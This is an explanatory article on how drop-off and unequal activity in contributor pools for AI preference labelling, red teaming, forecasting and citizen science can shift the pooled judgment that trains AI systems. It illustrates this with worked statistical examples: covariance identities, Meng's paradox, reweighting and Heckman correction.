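# Who keeps contributing to human oversight of AI: drop-off from sign-up to sustained work, and its effect on the collective judgment

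## Contributor pools, the stages of drop-off and the path into an AI system

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge how those systems behave. Some people read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Others try to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, so that its developer can fix the flaw. Forecasters estimate the probability of future events, and researchers compare an AI system's forecasts with theirs. A project's contributor pool is everyone who has signed up for it or whom its organiser has recruited. In most pools a small minority does most of the work, and most members do little or nothing.

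In volunteer projects, a few people usually do most of the work, a pattern researchers call participation inequality. Haklay (2016), in *Why is participation inequality important?*, finds that it has persisted across twenty years of volunteer mapping and citizen science, online and offline, and expects it in new projects too. A popular shorthand is the 90-9-1 rule, in which 90% of people only look on, 9% contribute a little and 1% supply most of the content. The concern for AI oversight is that the people who leave might have judged differently from those who stay, in which case the AI system learns from a different verdict. If they would have judged the same way, the project loses only volume.

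### Kinds of pool

In preference labelling, people record which of two or more AI answers they judge better, or more harmful. Professional workforces produce most of this preference data for the best-known models, usually through vendors. Some people also contribute without pay. Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote, and users of chat products click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Paid labellers often do not choose the standard they apply. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that a project manager or the client who ordered the data commonly decides which values come first.

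Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave so that its developer can find and fix the flaws. Red teamers may be contractors, people competing for prizes in a public contest, or volunteers. The same workforce can do several jobs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

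In crowd forecasting, people estimate the probabilities of future events and a platform combines their estimates. Some tournaments pay prizes, while others offer points and a place on a leaderboard. Citizen science asks volunteers to do research tasks such as classifying photographs of galaxies or wild animals. Volunteer computing asks less of people, who install a program that runs a research project's calculations while their computer is idle. They make no judgments, so when they leave, the project loses processing time but no collective judgment is skewed. Both kinds of volunteer project are relevant here because they have long, detailed activity records.

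A volunteer who stops contributing has probably lost interest or run out of time, but a paid labeller may have had no more work to do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, describes vendors who schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, much as AI laboratories schedule their computing clusters. A gap in a paid labeller's record may therefore reflect the vendor's schedule rather than anything about the worker.

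### From invitation to used data

Participation has up to six stages. An organiser invites people or posts an open call, and some of them sign up. Fewer make a first contribution. Some of these return on another day, and a few become sustained contributors, who return repeatedly over the life of the project. A one-time contributor takes part in a single session or on a single day and does not come back.

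The sixth stage is inclusion in the data that the project uses, which the organiser alone decides. In the typical six-week contract for preference data that Lambert describes, the vendor delivers weekly batches, the first weeks are partly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. A labeller who worked only in the first week could have passed every earlier stage and still have no effect on the model.

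In a hypothetical pool, ten people signed up for a four-week labelling project and together made 100 judgments.

| Person | Judgments | Weeks active |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1 to 4 |
| B | 18 | 1 to 4 |
| C | 5 | 1 to 3 |
| D | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| E | 2 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 1 |
| H | 0 | none |
| I | 0 | none |
| J | 0 | none |

Suppose contributors H and I lost interest before starting, and J failed the qualification test. The table shows zero for all three, but H and I are cases of attrition, the loss of contributors who choose to leave between one stage and the next. J is a case of screening, the organiser's decision to admit, keep or remove contributors. A reminder might bring H back, but it would not change J's result.

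A and B both stayed to the end and the organiser removed neither, yet A did almost four times as much as B. This unequal volume would produce a small active core even in a project that nobody ever left. A may be keener or faster, or the platform may have offered A more tasks. Attrition, screening and unequal volume usually operate together. Separating them requires the dates, the test results and the record of who received which tasks, as well as the final count of judgments per person.

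### Reading the measures

Concentration is how unequally contributions are spread across people, whatever the cause. The simplest measure is the share of contributions made by the top contributors. In this pool, the top 10% is one person, A, who made 70% of the judgments. This measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the other nine people divide the remaining 30%.

A Lorenz curve includes all ten people, ranked from least to most active, and plots their cumulative share of the judgments. The least active 30% made no judgments, the bottom half made 2%, the bottom 80% made 12% and the bottom 90% made 30%. Adding A, the most active person, brings the total to 100%. If everyone had made ten judgments, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The further it falls below that diagonal, the more concentrated the judgments are.

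The Gini coefficient measures this sag as the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. With both axes running from 0 to 1, the area under the diagonal is 0.5 and the area under this pool's curve is 0.106, so the coefficient is (0.5 − 0.106) / 0.5, or about 0.79. The coefficient would be 0 if everyone contributed equally. If one person did everything, it would be 0.9 in a pool of ten and close to 1 in a very large pool.

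The coefficient depends on who counts as a member. Excluding H, I and J, who never contributed, lowers it from 0.79 to 0.70, although nobody's behavior has changed. A project that publishes figures only for active contributors will therefore look more equal than one that counts everybody who signed up. Before comparing two coefficients, it helps to check at which stage each count began.

A retention curve shows the share of people who are active in each period. Of the seven who made a first contribution, four were active in the second week (57%), three in the third (43%) and two in the fourth (29%). As shares of everyone who signed up, those figures are 40%, 30% and 20%. The curve ignores how much each person does, so A and B count equally. The Lorenz curve accounts for amounts but not dates. If A had done all 70 judgments on the first day and never returned, the Lorenz curve and the Gini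 coefficient would not change, but retention in the fourth week would drop to one person in seven.

### How judgments reach an AI system

Preference data has the most direct route into an AI system, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert describes in three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, people compare pairs of its answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts human choices and can score any answer. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the scores are only a proxy for what people want and optimizing for them too strongly makes the model's answers worse.

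The usual reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If one answer's score exceeds another's by *d*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average penalty across comparisons, where each penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human's choice.

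That average is taken over comparisons, and the standard formula has no term for who made them, so a person's weight in the reward model is roughly that person's share of the data. Suppose all 100 judgments in the invented pool compared the same two answers, and that A always preferred the short one while the other six people always preferred the long one. The short answer would win 70 to 30, and the best fit would score it about 0.85 points higher. If each person had one vote, the short answer would lose six to one. Real datasets cover many thousands of questions, so the reward model learns A's general preference for brevity and applies it to questions that A never saw.

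In early work at Anthropic, labellers marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred an answer, but the developers kept only which answer they preferred when training the reward model, so a weak preference counted as much as a strong one. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, but whoever supplied most of the pairs still has most of the influence.

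When a red-teaming attack succeeds, a developer can pair the prompt with a safe reply and train a model on that example, or keep the prompt in a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for later models. Failed attacks are less useful for either purpose, so a red teamer may work for hours without adding anything to the data. Losing one labeller may barely change an average of many judgments, but losing one red teamer leaves a flaw unfixed if no one else would have found it.

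Arena also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in this case to turn votes into rankings. Each AI model gets one score, whereas a reward model gives one to each answer. The rankings don't train models directly, but developers who want a high place have a reason to train toward what voters like. Researchers use forecasts as human baselines. They put the same questions to a crowd and an AI system, combine the crowd's probabilities, often by taking the median, and score both against what happened. The baseline therefore depends on which forecasters were still answering.

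### Human judgment in training in 2026

This work once relied almost entirely on human comparisons. They are now one of several inputs, mainly because of their cost. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a judgment by an AI model at less than one cent. Using 2024 figures, ddkang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that good human data cost more than the marginal computing power for training.

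AI feedback replaces the human labeller with a language model that compares the answers, often using a list of principles written by people. Lambert describes human data as noisy but with little bias, and AI-made preference data as consistent but systematically biased. For instance, AI judges tend to rate their own answers higher. A developer who replaces a shrinking human pool with an AI judge therefore avoids attrition, but that one judge's biases affect every comparison it makes.

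Where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and much of programming, training can reward the model for correct answers instead of using human preferences. People still set the problems and build the checks. Some long-standing suppliers of human data have moved towards this work. Epoch AI, a research group, lists Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing among the companies that now build practice environments for reinforcement learning.

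*JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as two dominant forms of supervision for tasks without a checkable answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question, and an AI model usually does the grading. Rubrics are sometimes based on human preferences. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), general rubrics written by people predicted human choices between research reports hardly better than chance, while a rubric generator trained mainly on human preferences did much better. In such a system, one labeller's comparison can shape the criteria for many later answers, so each judgment from a narrow pool may have more effect than it did before.

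Developers' disclosures confirm that people are still involved. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify whether people or AI models made the choices. It also allows for training on chats that users have rated. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers user interactions, synthetic data from earlier models, and material that experienced professionals created to represent real office work. OpenAI's help page, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, also lists human trainers as a source and notes a growing use of synthetic data. Lambert expects the mixture to last. He recommends that small teams try AI feedback first, and thinks larger operations will probably add human feedback later, perhaps by sending the hardest cases to people.

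Nobody outside the companies can work out how large the human part is. The summaries that EU law requires from Anthropic and OpenAI do not give the number of labellers or comparisons, or how the work was divided among the labellers. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found published summaries vague and incomplete. In a preliminary count, it could find no summary for 46 models.

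## When losing contributors changes the collective judgment

Losing contributors changes a pooled verdict only if how much people contribute is related to how they judge. A short formula gives the size of the change.

### The covariance identity

Suppose a project asks everyone who signed up whether answer X is better than answer Y. Let *w* be the number of labels a person contributes, and let *y* be the share of the time that person prefers X. For people who never contribute, *w* is zero and *y* is the share of the time they would prefer X if they took part.

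The sign-up mean gives each person one vote, so it is the average of *y*. The pooled mean is the share of all labels that went to X. Each person adds about *w* × *y* labels for X, so the pooled mean is the average of *wy* divided by the average of *w*. The difference between the two is

pooled mean − sign-up mean = [mean(*wy*) − mean(*w*) × mean(*y*)] / mean(*w*)

The expression in square brackets is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *y*, which gives

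pooled mean − sign-up mean = Cov(*w*, *y*) / mean(*w*)

The covariance is positive when heavy contributors tend to like X more than other people do, negative when they tend to like it less, and zero when volume and judgment are unrelated. The number of people who leave doesn't appear in the formula, so a project can lose almost everyone and still reach the same verdict. Selective attrition, in which the people who leave would have judged differently from those who stay, can make the verdict misleading even when few people leave.

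The formula also doesn't distinguish between attrition, screening and unequal volume as causes of a low *w*, so a gap between the two means doesn't prove attrition.

### A pool of 1,000 people

In another invented pool, 1,000 people sign up. The 600 people of type A prefer X 40% of the time, and the 400 of type B prefer it 70% of the time. Half of each type contribute, and 40% of type A contributors return, compared with 20% of type B contributors. One-time contributors give 5 labels each, and those who return give 100 each.

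| Group | People | Labels each | Total labels | Preference for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, one-time | 180 | 5 | 900 | 40% |
| Type A, returning | 120 | 100 | 12,000 | 40% |
| Type B, one-time | 160 | 5 | 800 | 70% |
| Type B, returning | 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 70% |
| Never contributed | 500 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Average support for X among everyone who signed up is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 70%, or 52%, so the pool slightly prefers X. But type A made up 60% of sign-ups and supplied 73% of the labels. X received 8,520 of the 17,700 labels, or 48.1%, so the project would conclude that people prefer Y.

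The identity gives the same answer. The average sign-up contributed 17.7 labels, and the covariance is 8.52 − 17.7 × 0.52 = −0.684. Dividing by 17.7 gives −0.039, a fall of 3.9 percentage points.

The largest loss of people didn't change the collective judgment. Half the pool never contributed, but both types dropped out at the same rate, so the 500 contributors still preferred X 52% of the time on average. The judgment shifted only because the two types returned at different rates. If only 1% of each type had returned, the pooled labels would still have favored X 52% of the time. But if everyone who stayed gave the same number of labels, losing just 101 members of type B would flip the verdict to Y, even though the project would keep 90% of its pool.

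With a single pair of answers, the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula is the natural logarithm of X's share divided by Y's share. The sign-up mean gives ln(0.52/0.48), or +0.080, and the pooled labels give ln(0.481/0.519), or −0.076. Both gaps are small, but later training can amplify their effect on the model's choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an idealised case, in which training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is larger when the developer lets the model move further from its starting point. If X and Y start out equally likely and *β* is 10, the model chooses X over Y 69% of the time with a gap of +0.080 and 32% of the time with a gap of −0.076.

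Majority voting would have an even harsher effect. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training. If support for X fell from 52% to 48.1%, the training data would record Y instead of X as the better answer, without showing how close the vote was.

So far each person's taste has stayed fixed, but sustained contributors may change their standards as they work. Price's theorem, a version of the identity used in evolutionary biology, allows for this. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains that the change in a population's average trait is the sum of two terms. The first is the covariance between a parent's trait and its relative number of offspring, and the second is the change that arises because offspring don't perfectly resemble their parents. In labelling, the second term is the average change in people's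 judgments, weighted by how much they contribute. If practice made everyone who returned 3 points more favorable to X, the pooled figure would rise from 48.1% to about 50.8%. That would restore the original verdict, but only because the error from changing standards partly cancelled the error from drop-off.

### The effective number of contributors

Concentration also makes the result less certain, even when it causes no bias. The effective number of contributors is the number of equally active people whose average would be as variable as that of the actual, unequal pool. To calculate it, add up everyone's contributions and square the total, then divide by the sum of the squared contributions:

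effective number = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

In the example, that is 17,700² divided by (160 × 100² + 340 × 5²), or about 195, so the average from the project's 500 contributors is as variable as an average from 195 equally active people.

This calculation assumes that a person's hundredth label adds no information to their first. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes the case where this is true, in which each person has a fixed preference on a given comparison and would give the same answer if asked again. At the other extreme, if every label were an independent draw from the whole pool, the project would have 17,700 separate pieces of evidence.

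The difference affects how confident a developer can be in the result. With 17,700 independent labels, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, so 48.1% looks like a clear win for Y. The margin grows to about 7 points with 195 people, which is too wide to tell whether Y won.

Real projects fall somewhere in between, because people label many questions and their tastes carry over only partly from one to the next. If a few people do most of the labeling, even a correlation of 0.1 between two labels from the same person means the 17,700 labels provide only as much evidence as about 1,770 independent ones.

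These figures don't account for bias. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) distinguishes the usual effective sample size, which reflects only the extra variability from unequal weights, from a newer measure that includes selection bias. In the example, the average is already 3.9 points off. If each person has a fixed view, the pooled labels are as accurate as one vote each from roughly 90 people chosen at random from the sign-up list.

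Concentration and bias are nevertheless connected. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the identity can also take this form, where *ρ* is the correlation between *w* and *y*, *σ* is the standard deviation of *y*, and *N* is the number of sign-ups:

pooled mean − sign-up mean = *ρ* × *σ* × √(*N* / effective number − 1)

In the example, this is −0.13 × 14.7 points × 2.03, which is again −3.9 points. The square root is zero if all 1,000 people contribute equally, and about 32 if one person does everything. A given correlation between activity and opinion therefore causes more bias in a project where a few people do most of the work, though such a project isn't necessarily biased.

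### Meng's identity and the trouble with large samples

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived the best-known version of this formula for surveys, where each person either responds or doesn't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of a sample average as the product of three factors:

sample mean − population mean = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, and *ρ*, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between responding and the answer. The formula is the covariance identity with each *w* either zero or one. It is exact and needs no assumptions about probability, as long as the recorded answers are true.

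Random sampling works because it keeps *ρ* close to zero. Under random sampling, *ρ* is typically around 1/√(*N* − 1), where *N* is now the size of the population, or about 0.03 for a pool of 1,000 and 0.0001 for a population of 100 million. When people select themselves, *ρ* need not shrink as the population grows. A correlation too small to notice in a labelling team could therefore cause far more error than chance would in the ratings that users of a popular chatbot choose to give.

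Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large online survey, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million people is 0.06 points, but one that accounts for the correlation would be about 5 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

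The pattern appeared again in 2024. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) compared a large election survey with the results in each state. The error for Trump stayed within the expected range in small samples, such as those from Vermont and Wyoming, but exceeded ten standard errors in the largest, including California and Texas. The errors for Kamala Harris were less severe.

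*Big data, big problems* (2021) disputes the use of *ρ* as a general measure of data quality. It defends large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination against a critique that used Meng's framework, objecting that *ρ* doesn't account for errors other than sampling bias or show whether a survey can track trends. Both objections apply to AI feedback. If labellers misread the instructions, their answers will be wrong no matter who is in the pool. A pool with a constant bias may get the level of approval wrong but still show correctly that a new model is better than the last one.

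There is also evidence that participation can fall a long way without adding bias. *Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025) studied 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020 and found that response rates fell but bias did not rise. Earlier research is divided. Two meta-analyses found that response rates were a poor guide to bias, but a later one covering 69 papers found more bias where response rates were lower. Jabkowski and colleagues also point out that the largest possible bias grows as more people decline to take part, even if the actual bias doesn't.

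These results are only partly reassuring for AI oversight. The surveys began with random samples of the population, whereas most labelling pools begin with volunteers or people recruited by a vendor. Jabkowski and colleagues also measured bias by respondents' sex, which has a known benchmark. The balance of men and women could stay the same even if people with a particular opinion dropped out.

### Checkable answers and contested values

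Selective attrition can improve a project's results when its questions have right answers. Suppose the same 1,000 people check whether short computer programs work, and type A is right 90% of the time and type B 60%. Average accuracy across everyone who signed up is 78%. With the same drop-off as before, 82% of the pooled labels are correct, because type A, the more skilled group, did more of the work. If type B were the more skilled group, the same drop-off would make the labels less accurate.

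Some methods deliberately give more influence to more reliable people. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses one such method for comparison, a variant of the Bradley–Terry formula that multiplies the gap between two answers' scores by a reliability number for each person. A person with a number near zero is choosing almost at random and has little influence.

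Even on checkable questions, keeping only the best people can be a mistake. Suppose two skilled forecasters both overestimate a quantity by 6, and a weaker one underestimates it by 9. The average of all three is too high by 1. If the weaker forecaster leaves, the average is too high by 6, because that person's error no longer offsets the others'. The group's accuracy depends on both how good the remaining people are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

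When people disagree about values, there is no right answer that a skilled core of contributors could get closer to, and losing people changes whose views count. Halpern and colleagues explain that standard reward modelling treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If the disagreement is real, fitting the model amounts to holding a vote among the annotators.

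*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the example of two annotators, one who loves iced coffee and one who prefers it hot. Both compare coffees at different temperatures, and nobody records who made which choice. For many pairs the data come out near 50–50, which looks like indifference even though both people have strong preferences. If the person who likes hot coffee stops contributing, the new data look more consistent and show a clear preference for iced coffee, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

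A reliability score can therefore be harmful on contested questions. A member of a minority who consistently disagrees with the majority may look like a careless worker and be given less influence. An organiser who screens out labellers for disagreeing with their colleagues risks the same error. But some disagreement is noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion, a problem that also arises in the reanalyses of labelling data.

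Many AI labelling tasks mix questions that can be checked with questions about values. For example, a chemist is a better judge of whether a chatbot's instructions for making a poison would work, but has no special claim to decide whether the chatbot should discuss poisons with a novelist. Losing contributors creates a separate problem in red teaming, because a smaller pool may miss a rare flaw altogether, whatever happens to the average judgment.

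On contested questions, someone also has to decide whose views the average should represent. The sign-up list is only a convenient benchmark. If 73% of an AI system's users were type A, the pooled labels in the example would match the users better than the sign-up mean would. The same issue arises when developers test a system. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) warns that estimates of a system's usefulness will be biased if the raters differ systematically from the population of interest. It cites earlier work in which algorithms that did well against labels from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, did worse against labels from other groups.

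### Three kinds of missing data

The judgments that absent people would have made are missing data, and since the 1970s statisticians have studied when it is safe to ignore missing data. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) set out the conditions under which an analyst can leave out the process that caused the gaps. Textbooks divide missing data into three categories: missing completely at random, missing at random and missing not at random (*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*).

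Data are missing completely at random when everyone has the same chance of being missing. This would have been true of the invented pool if types A and B had returned at the same rate, and the raw average would then have been right apart from chance error.

Data are missing at random when the chance of being missing depends only on things the organiser has recorded. Despite the name, the losses can be very uneven. If the organiser knows each person's type, and people of the same type are equally likely to return whatever their views, the data are missing at random. The raw average is wrong, but the organiser has the information to correct it. In Rubin's theory, the process is then ignorable, provided a further technical condition holds. This means that a suitable analysis needs no separate model of why people left, though it must still account for who left.

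Data are missing not at random (the non-ignorable case) when the chance that a judgment is missing still depends on the judgment itself after the analyst has accounted for everything on record. The invented pool falls into this case if the organiser never recorded contributors' type, even though the people and their behavior are the same.

A project can't tell from its labels alone whether losing contributors has changed its collective judgment. As Meng points out, everyone in a sample has responded, so the sample contains no direct information about how responding relates to the answers. Election results eventually supply that missing information for polls, but preference labelling has no equivalent result. In *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials*, the National Academies (2010) similarly concluded that any inference from incomplete data in medicine rests on assumptions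 that nobody can test.

The range of possible answers can be very wide. In the example, 500 people never gave a label. The true sign-up mean would be 26% if none of them would have chosen X and 76% if all of them would have. Only an assumption about those people can narrow the range.

### Reweighting the people who remain

Reweighting gives contributors more or less influence than their number of contributions would, to correct for who is missing. The simplest version divides each label's weight by the number of labels that person gave, so every contributor counts equally. In the example, this brings the average back to 52%.

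Medical statisticians use this method when the number of records per person is related to the outcome. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) describes an experiment that exposes pregnant animals to a toxin and then examines their pups. The most susceptible mothers may have smaller litters and more pups with birth defects. An average over all pups therefore gives those mothers too little weight, just as an average over all labels gives too little weight to people who left early.

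Giving each contributor one vote can't represent people who never contributed. It worked in the example only because both types made a first contribution at the same rate. If 50% of type A and 30% of type B had contributed, the one-vote-each average would be 48.6%, and Y would still win.

Inverse-probability weighting goes further by estimating each person's chance of ending up in the data and weighting them by one divided by that chance. Suppose the organiser uses only the people who returned. A type A sign-up had a 50% chance of contributing and then a 40% chance of returning, or 20% overall. For type B, the overall chance was 50% × 20%, or 10%. Each returning type A member therefore gets a weight of 5, standing in for five sign-ups, and each returning type B member gets a weight of 10. The 120 type A people now represent 600 sign-ups, the 40 type B people represent 400, and the average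 is again 52%.

Analysts can build these weights stage by stage. *Adherence to antiretroviral therapy and drug resistance impact evolving viral suppression*, a study of children and adolescents with HIV in Kenya, used background information and earlier test results to estimate the chances of staying in the data at successive visits, then multiplied those chances together. A labelling project could do something similar, because even a one-time contributor leaves a few labels that give some indication of their views, although people who signed up and never contributed leave none.

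In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a related correction in a simulation. They used 3,000 tweets that people had already labelled as offensive or not, and assumed a population split evenly between people who were less likely and more likely to take offence. A balanced dataset had six labels per tweet from each type. An unbalanced one had six from the less easily offended type but only three from the more easily offended type. The correction copied those three labels so that each type had six.

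Language models trained on the unbalanced labels were worse at predicting what share of people would find a tweet offensive, especially when the two types differed more. Copying the missing group's labels fixed this. But a standard accuracy score, which counted only yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed between the datasets, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the effect. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the correction didn't clearly help except on the tweets that divided people most.

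The simulation was favorable to reweighting because people differed only by type and the researchers knew everyone's type. Eckman and colleagues stress that weighting reduces bias only when the characteristics it uses are related to the labels. Suppose the organiser of the 1,000-person pool recorded age instead of type, and every age group had the same 60–40 mix of types. Contributors of every age would return at the same rate, 32%, so everyone who returned would get the same weight and their average would stay at 47.5%. The model of who returns would fit each age group perfectly, and the organiser would have no sign that the average was still biased.

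According to *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*, the method works only if the data are missing at random and the weighting model is correct. Meng adds that uneven weights have a drawback even when they reduce bias. Someone who had only a 1% chance of staying counts as a hundred people, so a small error in that estimated chance can distort the whole average.

### Heckman's selection model

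The economist James Heckman proposed a way to handle selection on unrecorded factors in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979). The classic example is women's wages, which researchers can observe only for women who have jobs. Women who expect low pay may be less likely to take a job, so recorded wages are a misleading guide to what all women could earn. Heckman treats this bias as the effect of a variable missing from the analysis, and shows how to estimate that variable and include it.

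The model has one equation for staying and one for judging. A person stays if *a* + *v* is above zero, where *a* comes from recorded facts and *v* covers everything else. The person's judgment is *b* + *u*, where *b* also comes from recorded facts and *u* covers everything else. If *u* and *v* are correlated, people who stay for unrecorded reasons also judge differently for unrecorded reasons. When both follow a bell curve, with *v* scaled to a standard deviation of one, the average judgment of those who stay is

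*b* + *r* × *s* × *λ*

where *r* is the correlation between *u* and *v*, and *s* is the standard deviation of *u*. The last factor, *λ*, depends only on the chance of staying. It is close to zero when nearly everyone stays and grows as more people leave. If 16% of sign-ups stay, *λ* is about 1.52. With a correlation of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 15 points, the people who stay would be 4.6 points away from the full pool.

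The analyst first uses the records of everyone who signed up to estimate each person's chance of staying, and calculates *λ* from that. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression on the judgments of those who stayed, with *λ* as an extra variable. The coefficient on *λ* estimates *r* × *s*, which gives the size of the bias to remove.

To do this convincingly, the analyst needs something that affects whether people stay but not how they judge. A reminder sent to a random half of the pool might qualify. If it raised the share who stay from 16% to 30%, then with the numbers above, the average among those who stay would move 1.1 points closer to that of the full pool. The analyst would then use the model to estimate the whole 4.6-point bias from that 1.1-point change.

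The method can fail at this step because the reminder provides information only about people it can bring back. For people who would never return, the model relies on the assumed bell curve. The invented pool has two separate groups instead of a smooth spread of opinion, and a real pool might lose everyone who objects strongly to the labelling instructions. When people leave because of views that nobody recorded, inverse-probability weighting cannot adjust for those views, and Heckman's model assumes how they are distributed. If that assumption is wrong, the corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one.

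Better evidence has to come from the people who left. An organiser could choose some of them at random and pay them enough that nearly all answer. Meng argues that small, high-quality datasets should be given far more weight than their size suggests. But if 100 people cast one vote each, the margin of error is about 10 points, too wide to detect a 3.9-point shift on a single question. The organiser would need to ask each person many questions and look for consistent differences between those who left and those who stayed.

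## Activity records from citizen science and volunteer computing

The size of the shift in a pooled verdict depends on how unevenly people contribute and whether the most active people judge differently from the rest. Citizen-science platforms have tracked the unevenness for years because they log which account did each task and when. Their records provide much weaker evidence about differences in judgment.

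### Seven Zooniverse projects

Zooniverse is the largest online platform for citizen science. Its volunteers sort, mark or transcribe images such as telescope pictures and pages from old ships' logbooks, and each completed item counts as one classification. *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) uses daily activity records from the first 180 days of each of the seven projects that Zooniverse launched in 2010. The records cover 100,386 participants, although a person who joined two projects counts twice.

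On average, 27% of a project's participants returned on another day, from 17% to 40% depending on the project. The average time per active day ranged from 7 to 26 minutes across projects. In total, participants contributed 129,540 hours. Sauermann and Franzoni estimate that the same work would have cost about $1.5 million, whether valued at a student research assistant's wage or at Mechanical Turk prices.

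On Zooniverse, the top 10% of contributors made 79% of the classifications on average, and between 71% and 88% in individual projects. The Gini coefficient averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.77 to 0.91. Earlier studies found coefficients of 0.75 to 0.79 for open-source software and 0.92 or more for Wikipedia. The Zooniverse figures leave out people who created an account but never classified anything, so contributions would be even more unequal if everyone who signed up were counted.

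Returning contributed more to this pattern than working long sessions. Sauermann and Franzoni grouped participants by whether they came back on another day and whether their average time per active day was in the top tenth for their project. Those who met both criteria were 4–7% of participants but made the largest share of classifications in six of the seven projects. People who returned for short visits also contributed more than people who worked for a long time on a single day. The 73% of participants who never returned made 15% of the classifications.

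These volunteers worked mainly out of interest in the subject and received no prizes. Sauermann and Franzoni expect the general pattern to hold in projects that add points and competition, though drop-out rates may differ. In the game Citizen Sort, for instance, most players soon lost interest, and a small number contributed a disproportionate share of the playing time.

### How much weight the returners have

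Haklay advises anyone who analyses volunteer data to work out how participation inequality affects the results. In these projects, if returning volunteers are 27% of people and do 85% of the work, each does on average about 15 times as much as a one-time contributor. Counting every classification equally gives returning volunteers 85% of the say, rather than the 27% they would have with one vote per person.

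Suppose returners and one-time contributors differ by 10 percentage points on a question, and how much people contribute within each group is unrelated to their views. The pooled answer would then be 5.8 points closer to the returners' view than a vote of all contributors would be, since (0.85 − 0.27) × 10 = 5.8.

Concentration also reduces the effective number of contributors. If a project has 10,000 contributors and the top tenth do 79% of the work, the average judgment would be as variable as one from about 1,600 equally active people. This assumes that each person has a fixed view and that work is spread equally within the top tenth and equally among everyone else. In real projects, work is also unequal within those groups, so the effective number would be lower.

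Zooniverse normally shows each image to several volunteers, so a very active person has a little influence over many images but cannot outvote everyone else on any one of them. But most votes on a typical image still come from volunteers who return.

### New recruits and lengthening gaps

Sauermann and Franzoni also split each day's hours by when people had joined. Those who joined in a project's first week made up 22% of participants and contributed 33% of the hours over the 180 days. Their activity fell quickly. New people kept joining and did a significant amount of work in their first week, but not enough to offset this decline, so total daily hours tended to fall.

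Publicity interrupted the decline. One spike, around day 120, coincided with a *Time* magazine article about Planet Hunters in April 2011. Some spikes came from both returning and new volunteers, while others came mostly from new ones. The strong start may be partly due to Zooniverse announcing each new project to its existing members. A project without existing members to notify may grow more gradually.

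So by the sixth month, most of the work came from people who had joined after the first week. A pool that judges AI answers can likewise change its verdict through new arrivals, even if nobody with a particular opinion leaves. A news story about a chatbot's political bias might bring in hundreds of people who already believe the chatbot is biased. The organiser would welcome the rise in activity, but the pooled ratings would shift for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's behavior.

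Even committed volunteers slowed down. Among the 4% of participants who were active on at least seven days, the average wait was 5.2 days between the first and second active days and 8.3 days between the sixth and seventh. The true slowdown may have been sharper, because these averages leave out anyone who slowed down so much that they had not reached a seventh active day by day 180.

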